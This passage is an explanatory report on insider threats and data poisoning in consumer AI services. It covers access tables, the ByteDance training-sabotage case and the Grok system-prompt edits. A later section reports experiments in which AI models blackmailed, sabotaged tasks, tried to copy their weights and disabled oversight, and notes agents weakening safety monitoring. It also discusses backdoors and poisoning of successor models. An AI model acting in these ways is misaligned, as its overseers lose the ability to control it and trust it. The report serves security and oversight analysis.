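# Insider threats and data poisoning in mass-market AI services

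## How a mass-market AI service is built and who can reach its data and models

An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. An insider threat is the risk that an insider uses that access to cause harm, either deliberately or through carelessness. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what an AI model learns. The poisoner can be an insider who edits a company's private data, or an outsider who publishes text where the company will collect it.

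Both dangers take a particular form in mass-market AI services, the chatbots and assistants that a few companies offer to the general public. Each service holds the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people and answers them all with the same few models. The harm one person can do depends on which part of the service they can reach. The US company OpenAI has published a good deal about how it builds and runs its chatbot, ChatGPT. Its competitor Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published more about the people who work on such a service.

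### From web pages to a trained model

A chatbot's answers come from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for that text: public web pages, data from partner companies, and material that users, paid human trainers and researchers provide. OpenAI also uses synthetic data, which it creates with the help of its existing models. The datasets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Anthropic uses a similar mix of web crawling, its own products, licensed data, human annotation and synthetic data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

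Engineers clean this text before training starts. OpenAI's filters remove hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information, and its engineers remove duplicates. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same preparation as standard for language models. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so software does nearly all of the sorting.

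Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. OpenAI gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are largely random. The training software compares the model's guesses with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It repeats this across millions of sentences. OpenAI stresses that the finished model does not keep copies of the sentences. This fairly describes the mechanism but does not guarantee that the training data stays secret. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI, includes attacks that extract training data from a model by prompting it.

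Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They also log how well each checkpoint predicts text, so crude damage to the weights shows up as a sudden rise in error, as Banerjee and Aarne explain in *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with advanced models. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it.

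A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which uses mostly private data, shapes how it treats users. Vassilev and colleagues set out the steps for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type:

1. People write ideal answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them.
2. People compare alternative answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer.
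3. The assistant practises on further requests, and the training software reinforces the answers that the reward model scores highly.

Post-training data is scarce and of high quality, unlike the plentiful, low-quality data used in pre-training, so a fairly small body of human judgements influences every later conversation.

The two stages also differ in who can tamper with them. Anyone can put up a web page or a public code repository and hope that a crawler collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Reaching private post-training data mostly requires inside access, and an insider can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely, though they have not measured it, that companies vet post-training data less rigorously, because companies expect attacks from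 the open web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

### From the model to the user's screen

To offer the model to the public, the company copies the finished weights onto serving computers in its own data centres or those of a cloud host. When a user types a question, software on these machines assembles a longer text for the model. This text starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with the opening "You are a helpful financial assistant". The conversation so far follows, along with any documents or web pages the software has fetched. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a fetched web page can sometimes work as a command. For the same reason, anyone who edits the system prompt can alter the chatbot's conduct in every conversation that uses it, without touching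 the weights.

Safety filters also surround the model. Most are classifiers, smaller programs that check what goes in and what comes out and block certain material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts classifiers and system prompts as features connected to the model, and points out that a thief who takes the weights can run them without those protections. An internal setting can also disable the filters. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic.

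After the model answers, the service stores the exchange. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has already unlinked it from the user's account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. "Temporary" chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A security commentator notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Its reason is that someone planning a cyberattack may send many requests that look harmless individually and reveal the plan only when read together. These logs help to catch abusers, but they also hold a large amount of private text.

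Two further features give the service access to more of a user's data. Memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Connected accounts let the assistant work with the user's mailbox, files or calendar, which makes it an agent, meaning software that takes its own actions towards a goal. A breach can then expose or alter data that the user never typed into the chat window.

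Many people also use these models through another company's product. A shop's help chatbot may pass each question to OpenAI through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The question may also go through a reseller, which sells access to models it does not run. Or the shop may instead use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for other companies' products. Each business along the way handles the customer's words. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI may store API customers' prompts and responses in logs for abuse monitoring. The shop can also keep its own record.

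Finally, user conversations can become training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. If a user gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. It does not train on business or API data by default. Ratings give outsiders a limited way to influence post-training because, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, organised users could prompt the model for bad answers and then rate them highly.

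### Who can read, change or copy what

An outsider has to break in before poisoning data or stealing weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that this is easier for insiders, who already have working credentials and know the systems. Many more people than the research staff have some form of access.

OpenAI allows a limited number of its own and its service providers' personnel to view users' content. They may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle legal matters, or improve OpenAI's models if the user has not opted out. The company says it monitors and logs all such access. It may also send selected portions of content to outside firms for data annotation (labelling and rating examples).

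Annotation takes a lot of people. Roughly 50,000 had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms during the months when the filters were off, and they generated about 133 million exchanges with its models, The Next Web reported. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. This is much more limited access than being able to read customers' chats or copy weights, but it means that a large and loosely screened workforce supplies human judgements used in training.

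Outside researchers form a smaller group. In 2026 Anthropic ran analyses for partners at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on samples of about 250,000 consumer conversations each. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the set-ups beforehand. In October the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This access is meant to let outsiders check safety claims that Anthropic cannot fully document in public, but it also lets more people see sensitive material.

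AI agents now have access too. The Next Web reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, and for one review Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue employee or model could corrupt with such access: synthetic training data, the practice environments for reinforcement learning, evaluations, and the training code.

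Access to the weights is usually more restricted. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorise access and limits how much data can leave the systems that store the weights.

The table shows what each group can technically do in the normal course of its work, whether or not a rule forbids it. Companies describe their access rules only in outline, so many entries are inferences from what a job requires.

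| Stage | Who normally has access | Read | Change | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web collection and filtering | Data engineers; partner companies; anyone who publishes online | Engineers: the whole dataset | Engineers: data and filters. Partners and web authors: their own material | Engineers: the whole dataset |
| Pre-training | Researchers; engineers; AI agents that write code; cloud hosts | Staff: data and code. Agents: whatever their task opens to them | Staff and agents: training code and synthetic data | Staff: data and code. Hosts: what their machines hold, unless encryption prevents it |
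| Checkpoints and finished weights | A restricted group of researchers and engineers; cloud hosts; inference providers | Yes, but only as numbers | Yes, by further training or by swapping the file | Yes, and a copy is enough to run the model |
| Post-training | Researchers; data labellers and their vendors; AI models that write or grade examples | Researchers: all examples. Labellers: their own tasks | Researchers: data and scoring. Labellers and AI models: the answers and ratings they supply | Researchers: whole datasets. Labellers: what appears on their screens |
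| System prompt and safety filters | Product and safety engineers; companies that build on the model | Engineers: both. Builders: their own system prompt | Engineers: both. Builders: their own system prompt |
| Serving computers | Infrastructure engineers; cloud hosts; inference providers; resellers | Live prompts and answers, unless encryption prevents it | Engineers, hosts and providers: the traffic and the running model. Resellers: the traffic only | Engineers, hosts and providers: traffic and weights. Resellers: the traffic only |
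| Conversation logs | Support staff; abuse investigators; lawyers; service providers; database engineers | Yes, for the purposes that company policy allows | Database engineers | Database engineers: in bulk. Others: the conversations they open |
| Memory and connected accounts | The user; the assistant; support staff; storage engineers | User and assistant: everything the user has linked. Staff: stored memories | User and assistant: memories, and files or messages in linked accounts. Engineers: stored memories | User and assistant: linked content. Engineers: stored memories |
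| Conversations and ratings that return to training | Users; data labellers; researchers | Researchers: the selected set. Labellers: samples | Users: their own chats and ratings. Labellers: labels. Researchers: the selection | Researchers: the selected set |

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort the harms that can follow into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping data from people who are not authorised to see it. A support worker breaches it by looking up a neighbour's conversations about an illness. Integrity means keeping data, models and instructions free of unauthorised changes. An engineer breaches it by secretly editing the system prompt so that the chatbot favours one brand of medicine. Availability means keeping the service running when people need it. An administrator attacks it by wiping the serving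 computers, which takes the chatbot offline.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies protect availability best, because an outage costs them revenue at once. They say confidentiality is getting more attention, but integrity gets too little. Their ranking makes sense partly because users notice within minutes when a chatbot is down, while a chatbot that somebody has tampered with may keep giving fluent and mostly useful answers. The categories overlap, and Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning under all three because poisoned data can make a model useless, distort its answers or cause it to reveal private information.

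### Why a learned behaviour is harder to inspect than a line of code

Suppose a programmer adds a line of code to an ordinary messaging program to send a copy of every message to an outside address. A colleague can find the line and understand what it does. The version history shows who added it and when, and deleting it stops the copying.

If a language model has learned to favour a brand of medicine, the preference lies in the combined effect of a very large number of weights, and no single line of code or weight encodes it. Comparing two checkpoints is not much help in finding it, because ordinary training also changes weights throughout the model. Poisoned examples can therefore bias a model while leaving, in Banerjee and Aarne's words, "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

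Investigators have to work more indirectly. They can search the training data, if they still have it and know what to look for, or question the model many times and study its answers. Questioning works reasonably well for a bias that is always present. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, expect evaluators to find a consistent political slant by asking about politics repeatedly. Questioning works much less well for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a rare phrase or a feature of the setting, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testers who never happen to supply it will see nothing wrong.

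## Who counts as an insider, and what insiders have done to AI systems

An engineer who quietly edits a chatbot's instructions is an insider because the company gave the engineer access, unlike a hacker who breaks in and does the same damage with the same edit. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for a London defence think tank, defines an insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Trusting people, on this account, means giving them access to things of value, and they betray that trust when they exploit the access, or intend to, for unauthorised purposes.

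Official American definitions are wider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects several. The National Insider Threat Task Force, a federal body, counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and the cybersecurity agency CISA includes carelessness and mistakes. CISA also treats a "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access, so an engineer who knows where the monitoring is weak has more access than their permissions alone give them.

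The two approaches differ on whether careless employees count. Someone who sends customer records to the wrong address has not exploited anything, and "betrayal" is an odd word for that mistake. The wider definition, which includes carelessness, is more useful for a mass-market service because a mistaken setting can affect as many users as a malicious one. For example, the setting that left Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for eleven months was apparently an oversight.

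Motive still matters, because a measure that stops one kind of person may do nothing about another. The people who misuse access to an AI system fall roughly into these groups:

- A malicious insider intends the harm, or intends a gain that causes it. Banerjee and Aarne name ideology and personal grievance among the motives.
- A careless insider makes a mistake, such as leaving a safeguard off or a database open.
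- A well-meaning but unauthorised insider believes that a change will help and makes it without the approval it needs.
- A bribed or coerced insider acts for somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne expect foreign intelligence services to recruit staff at AI companies. They worry less about criminals tampering with models, because stealing the weights or holding data to ransom pays better.
- An outsider with stolen credentials is not an insider, since nobody granted the access, but looks like one to the company's computers. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's study, Chinese operatives trick pre-training engineers into giving up their credentials, study the company's data filters from inside, and then flood public code sites with text that will pass them.

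An access log does not record why someone made a change. If one engineer's account changed one file at night, every entry on this list is a possible explanation, and investigators usually have to work out the motive afterwards, if they can.

Two criminal cases from 2026 show why this matters. In August, China's top prosecution office publicised Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. A court had sentenced an algorithm engineer, whom the reports call only Wang, to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. Wang must also pay the company about 204,000 yuan, according to the business daily 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026). Wang had joined the company in January 2024 to work on AI-made short dramas. The broadcaster 北京新闻广播's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) reports that Wang deleted a huge quantity of the company's core AI data in order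 to do private work on the side. Wang fits the malicious group, although the aim seems to have been to earn a second income rather than to harm the company.

The other case concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom US prosecutors accused of stealing AI trade secrets to help two Chinese companies. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, upheld the guilty verdict for trade-secret theft but overturned the convictions for economic espionage. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Both charges rested on the same access and theft, and the prosecution failed only to prove whom Ding meant to serve. That intent also distinguishes a recruited agent from a thief working alone.

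Both cases involved taking or destroying something. Tampering with a model during training is harder to notice. The best-documented example comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao.

### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, was an intern at ByteDance from 2021 until the company dismissed him in August 2024. The Chinese technology column 申妈的朋友圈 (2026), in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, describes an internal notice from that November in which ByteDance gave staff its reasons. According to the notice, Tian wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training runs. The company said he did it because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. Teams like this usually compete for time on GPUs, the chips used for training.

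The case first became public as a rumour in October 2024, when posts on Chinese social media described an intern who had planted malicious code on thousands of GPUs and then sat through meetings about the faults "pretending to be clueless". The posts put the damage at up to ten million dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern but said that reports of 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated". It added that the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives the ten million dollars as fact in its headline but traces the figure to social media in the article itself.

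ByteDance at first left it to Tian's university to discipline him. People inside the company told 申妈的朋友圈 that it went to court because Tian kept denying the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. The suit, in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court, sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reported that legal experts thought the sum consistent with ByteDance's direct losses, such as wasted computing power. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that Chinese companies often sue employees, but that a claim of this size against an intern is unusual.

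The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a report by Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says that the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern's pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the two penalties may be the same money. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

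In October 2026 Tian, who had by then raised nearly $30 million for his own AI company, gave his version on a podcast. He admitted interfering with a colleague's programs. He said another intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that a complaint to the person in charge had changed nothing. Tian therefore used GPT to write a program that would make the other intern's jobs stop or hang. He denied wanting GPUs for himself and called his motive "simple justice". A group of colleagues then circulated a document that contradicted him on almost every point, and three of them signed it.

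| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, October 2026 | Colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | June and July 2024 | About five interventions in about ten days | Four months |
| Target | A research project in the commercial technology team | One other intern's programs | LlamaGen, a small project led by an intern, and then Goku, a much larger video-generation project |
| Reason | Anger over the sharing of resources | Retaliation for that intern's treatment of others | The attacks moved to the project that was receiving more GPUs |
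| Harm | Wasted resources, with no effect on commercial projects | Damage to the other intern's experiments, and wasted time for colleagues | Months of fault-finding by researchers and infrastructure staff |

凤凰网 checked who the three signatories were. All had been interns at ByteDance, and two shared first authorship of the Goku paper. They were in a position to know, though this does not confirm everything they allege. Tian's earlier denials count against his account, if ByteDance's staff describe them correctly. The colleagues had a purpose beyond setting the record straight, since the document urges investors to make their own enquiries before giving Tian money.

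By the colleagues' account, the tampering could have lasted so long because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. When a few machines misbehaved, the team could not tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code was at fault. Because the faults came and went on their own, a run that recovered after a fix did not show that the fix had worked. The colleagues say Tian joined the debugging discussions throughout. On 30 July 2024 a team member happened to notice strange edits to the code that feeds data into training on one machine. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. A day later the team found more code in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training.

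If this is right, the evidence that identified a suspect existed all along, but nobody had a reason to look at it while the problem looked like an ordinary malfunction. ByteDance says the 2024 rumour got the number of GPUs wrong, but the rumour's account of an intern attending meetings about his own sabotage matches what the colleagues later said under their own names.

The reports describe code that stopped or spoiled training runs. None describes a model that learned a hidden behaviour, so the affair was not data poisoning in the usual sense, although Chinese headlines call it a "poisoning". Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of attack on training infrastructure quite plausible but leave it outside their study. It is easier than steering a model, because anything that breaks the run will do. The case shows that an intern had enough access to alter training code, and that skilled colleagues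 could work on the resulting faults for weeks or months without suspecting that someone had caused them.

In the document, the colleagues also allege that Tian offered them a demonstration of an image model he was training, but that the demonstration actually ran PixArt, an open-source model. They say he set the software to add a word to every request so that its pictures would not match PixArt's. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this allegation when 凤凰网 published. This would be a small version of the model swap that worries Banerjee and Aarne. People who see only a model's outputs cannot easily tell whose weights produced them.

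### Grok's system prompt, February and May 2025

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved no tampering with training, only edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI left the prompt open to users, and several posted the line on the social network X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real. He wrote that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) also quotes Babuschkin's remark that this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that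 xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

On this account, the employee meant well but acted without authorisation. Grok had been generating answers for some users that said Musk spreads lies. The week before, it had generated answers that said both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI had hurried to patch that. An engineer who had just watched the company correct one embarrassing answer might well think that correcting another was part of the job.

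Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the system "working as it should". The open prompt did work, since it let outsiders read the instruction for themselves, but xAI's internal checks did not stop one person's edit from reaching the public product without anyone else's approval.

The change in May was cruder and spread more widely. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. xAI later said the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A person who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim largely unsupported by evidence, and about the song "Kill the Boer". According to VentureBeat, the subject came up in nearly every thread, whatever the user had asked. A subtler instruction, affecting only questions about South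 Africa, would have looked much more like an ordinary opinion and might have lasted longer.

xAI published an explanation the next day. It called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, and it had by then reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, it said, but somebody had "circumvented" it. The company did not explain how, and as VentureBeat noted, it gave no names and no technical detail. The person may have held a right to override the review, used another employee's account, or found a route that the review did not cover. Each would call for a different repair.

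xAI made three promises:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could review each change and comment on it.
2. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

The first promise is the easiest to check from outside, and VentureBeat described the prompts as public at the time. Publication helps only if the live service uses the published text, and outsiders cannot confirm that by reading GitHub. The other two promises concern the company's internal practices.

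Events in July gave reason to doubt at least the third. Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had "improved" significantly. In the following days the chatbot praised Hitler and repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in a single hour. Fourteen senators and two House members, from both parties, described these events in a letter to Musk (U.S. Senate, 2025). They recalled xAI's promise that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review, and asked, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?"

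More than two months after the promise, these legislators still did not know what xAI had done to keep it. The letter links the July output to an update that Musk had announced. A change can pass every internal check and still produce terrible answers, so the output does not show that somebody evaded review again. It is hard to reconcile with round-the-clock monitoring, though, because a team on watch should have noticed a hundred repetitions in an hour. If the team existed, it may have been slow, or it may have lacked the power to switch the bot off.

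### Incidents that stay inside the company

These cases are a poor guide to how often insiders misuse AI systems, because companies seldom have to describe such incidents and prefer to give only totals when they do. ByteDance said it dismissed 65 employees for disciplinary violations in one quarter and referred seven to the judicial authorities (Yicai Global, 2026). Those figures cover the whole company and do not show whether any of the dismissals involved a model or a user's data.

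When a company does describe a case, its account is usually the only one available. Nearly everything public about the person who edited Grok's prompt in February comes from Babuschkin's posts, and nearly everything about the edit in May comes from one statement by xAI. In both accounts, the blame falls on an individual, which is convenient for xAI as the employer but may also be true. More is known about the ByteDance case only because the parties fought publicly, first in court and then over Tian's new company. Without the rumours of October 2024, the case might have ended with a dismissal and a letter to a university.

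The known cases are limited to those that somebody noticed. The May prompt produced absurd replies, the February prompt was open for anyone to read, and a ByteDance researcher discovered the tampering by luck. An insider who made a small change that caused no visible fault would not appear in this record. Intelligence agencies have long faced the same problem. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state, escaped detection for decades. The RUSI commentary warns that the most capable insiders may never be discovered. The public cases therefore do not show that insiders are mostly clumsy, or that tampering mostly comes from junior staff.

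### When an executive orders the change

During the row over the May prompt, a writer for *Rolling Stone* asked Grok whether the "rogue employee" was Musk. The chatbot replied that this was doubtful, since the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply has no value as evidence, because a language model has no information about who edited its prompt. But it illustrates a difficulty with defining insiders by authorisation, since a boss may be able to authorise his own changes.

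Defining an insider threat by a lack of permission seems to excuse the people who grant permission. If Musk had ordered the February instruction himself, which Babuschkin denies, it would have had the same wording and the same effect on everyone who asked Grok about misinformation. But it would not have been an unauthorised change, because Musk is in charge of xAI.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives deserve particular scrutiny as insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the people who would review their conduct. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a period when AI abilities jump suddenly, because a chief executive might then be tempted or pressured to give a very capable model a secret loyalty to one person. Such a model could run influence campaigns for that person. They cite Enron, the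 blood-testing company Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. These cases show that executives sometimes deceive the public on a large scale, but they were other kinds of fraud and aren't evidence that any AI executive has done this.

Owners, however, ordinarily have the right to decide what their product is like. A newspaper proprietor who tells the editor which candidate to support has not attacked the newspaper. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the parallel, noting that news networks have editorial policies, social media companies moderate content, and employers restrict what staff may say, so the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred. They also accept that people disagree about what counts as neutral and that official assessments of bias easily become political.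 Every system prompt reflects somebody's choices. If each choice that critics dislike counted as an insider attack, the term would mean little, and whoever got to apply it would gain considerable power over what chatbots may say.

The newspaper comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a newspaper's readers all see the same page and can judge its slant together, while a chatbot answers each person in private. A proprietor also depends on journalists, who can object, resign or tell a rival paper. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that autonomous AI systems could erase the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. One reason to take this seriously is that the owner of such a system would not depend on employees who could object.

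Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a hidden change violates it even if an executive approved the change. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because companies keep many prompts and training methods confidential for commercial reasons. It works better if one also asks whom the executive is deceiving. An instruction is editorial policy, however one-sided, if the board and the safety reviewers know about it and it agrees with what the company tells its users. But an executive who hides it from the people responsible for checking such things is misusing access that the company granted for its own purposes, and fully counts as an insider.

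By this test, the February instruction would be a borderline case even if Musk had ordered it. Users could read it, so it was hardly secret, but it conflicted with his description of Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The test gives no clear answer when one person owns the company and controls its board, because there may be nobody inside the company to deceive. The company would then be misleading its customers, which is closer to the Volkswagen case than to the ByteDance one, and internal controls cannot be expected to stop it.

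Insiders at every level warrant concern, not only executives. Banerjee and Aarne add that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and model weights, and that their actions attract less attention inside an organisation than an executive's.

### AI agents with privileged access

AI agents now write code and read internal documents at AI companies, using access that somebody granted them. In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer argue that their definition of an insider still works with "person" replaced by "entity". Like people, AIs vary in how trustworthy they are, and their behaviour emerges from a complex system. They can do harm by mistake, and a hostile state or a criminal can subvert them. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones because they can take in more information and are better at finding patterns in it, presumably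 including the patterns that a monitoring system looks for. They concede that few real examples were public when they wrote in 2025, and mention only one, a robot that "kidnapped" twelve other robots.

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, make a more detailed case. They reduce the official American definitions to two elements. An insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, whether intentionally or not. They then look for each element in AI models.

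AI models already have insider access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. The memorandum's evidence of harmful actions comes mainly from experiments, in which models have passed information to outsiders without telling the people they worked for, resorted to blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Some have also secretly tried to use forbidden tools, or tried to disable the mechanisms that oversee them. The memorandum concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. However, most of the US rules it examines define an insider as a person or as personnel, so a security programme can comply fully without ever checking an AI agent.

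Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in adversarial experiments will not necessarily do so in real work. In October 2026, however, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during ordinary work.

But "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, because much of what organisations know about insiders concerns human motives. Employers screen applicants and watch for grievances that could turn employees against the company. They also rely on fear of punishment. Banerjee and Aarne think the prospect of prosecution deters some human insiders, even though nobody has yet tested in court how US computer-crime law applies to staff who subvert a model using access they legitimately hold. An AI agent has no career to lose and cannot go to prison, so Banerjee and Aarne treat misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not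 intend, as a separate threat. In their analysis, such an agent is limited by the environment it runs in. They are particularly concerned that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor and so pass its goals on.

The objection is sound for controls, but agents still fit the definition. The official American wording already covers people who do harm unwittingly and therefore have no motive. If a tired administrator who deletes the wrong database is an insider, so is an agent that deletes it after misreading an instruction, whether or not the agent "wanted" anything.

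Some methods for managing staff carry over to AI agents better than others. The RUSI commentary divides these methods into checks before granting trust, monitoring afterwards, and the governance that supports both. An agent has no references or criminal record to check, and Martin and Mercer admit that nobody knows what early warning signs to look for. They add that many established practices for human staff also have little solid evidence behind them. But an employer can put an agent through thousands of staged temptations before giving it real access, which no employee would tolerate. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such testing in conditions that match the intended job. They also recommend continuous monitoring that can block an action promptly, and further controls to contain a model that gets past the testing and the monitoring.

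Some deterrence remains, because a person decided what the agent could access. An engineer who gives an agent access to every customer record when the task needs only ten has been careless. Courts and the employer can still hold that engineer responsible, however they regard the agent.

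## How scale changes the harm from one breach or one change

An engineer who gives an agent every customer record when its task needs ten makes the same mistake whether the company has a thousand customers or a billion, but the larger company can lose far more. This happens through two separate mechanisms, which size affects differently. One breach of shared storage can expose everyone's data, which mainly threatens confidentiality. One change to a shared model or instruction can alter the answers everyone gets, which mainly threatens integrity.

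### How many people use the main services

ChatGPT has the largest audience. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. An OpenAI product lead said the service had added 200 million weekly users in two months, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reported. That increase is larger than Grok's monthly audience. Google's Gemini app grew from 950 million monthly users in July to more than a billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026).

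| Service | Users | Period counted | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Gemini | More than 1 billion | Month | Google, August 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | Meta, May 2025 |
| Claude | About 245 million | Month | Estimate by Sensor Tower, May 2026 |
| Grok | 117 million | Month | SpaceX share filing, for March 2026 |

These figures are only roughly comparable because weekly counts leave out people who use a service once a month, and companies count users differently. In May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. Meta has not updated its total since May 2025, and Anthropic has never published one.

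Many people also use a model through products other than its developer's app. According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), other companies' products send Google's models nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API. A fault in a model's weights would affect those products' customers even if they have never opened the Gemini app, whereas a bad line in the app's system prompt would affect only the app's users.

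### Many people's data in one place

Suppose that one country has a single AI service with 1 billion users, and that another has 1,000 separate services with 1 million users each. Every service has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a breach exposes everyone who uses that service. The figures are illustrative. To find the expected number of people exposed in a year, multiply each service's users by its chance of a breach and add up the results:

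- One large service: 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million people.
- A thousand small services: 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 million = 10 million people.

On average, then, concentration makes no difference. But the two countries would have very different years.

| | One service with 1 billion users | 1,000 services with 1 million users each |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in an average year | 10 million | 10 million |
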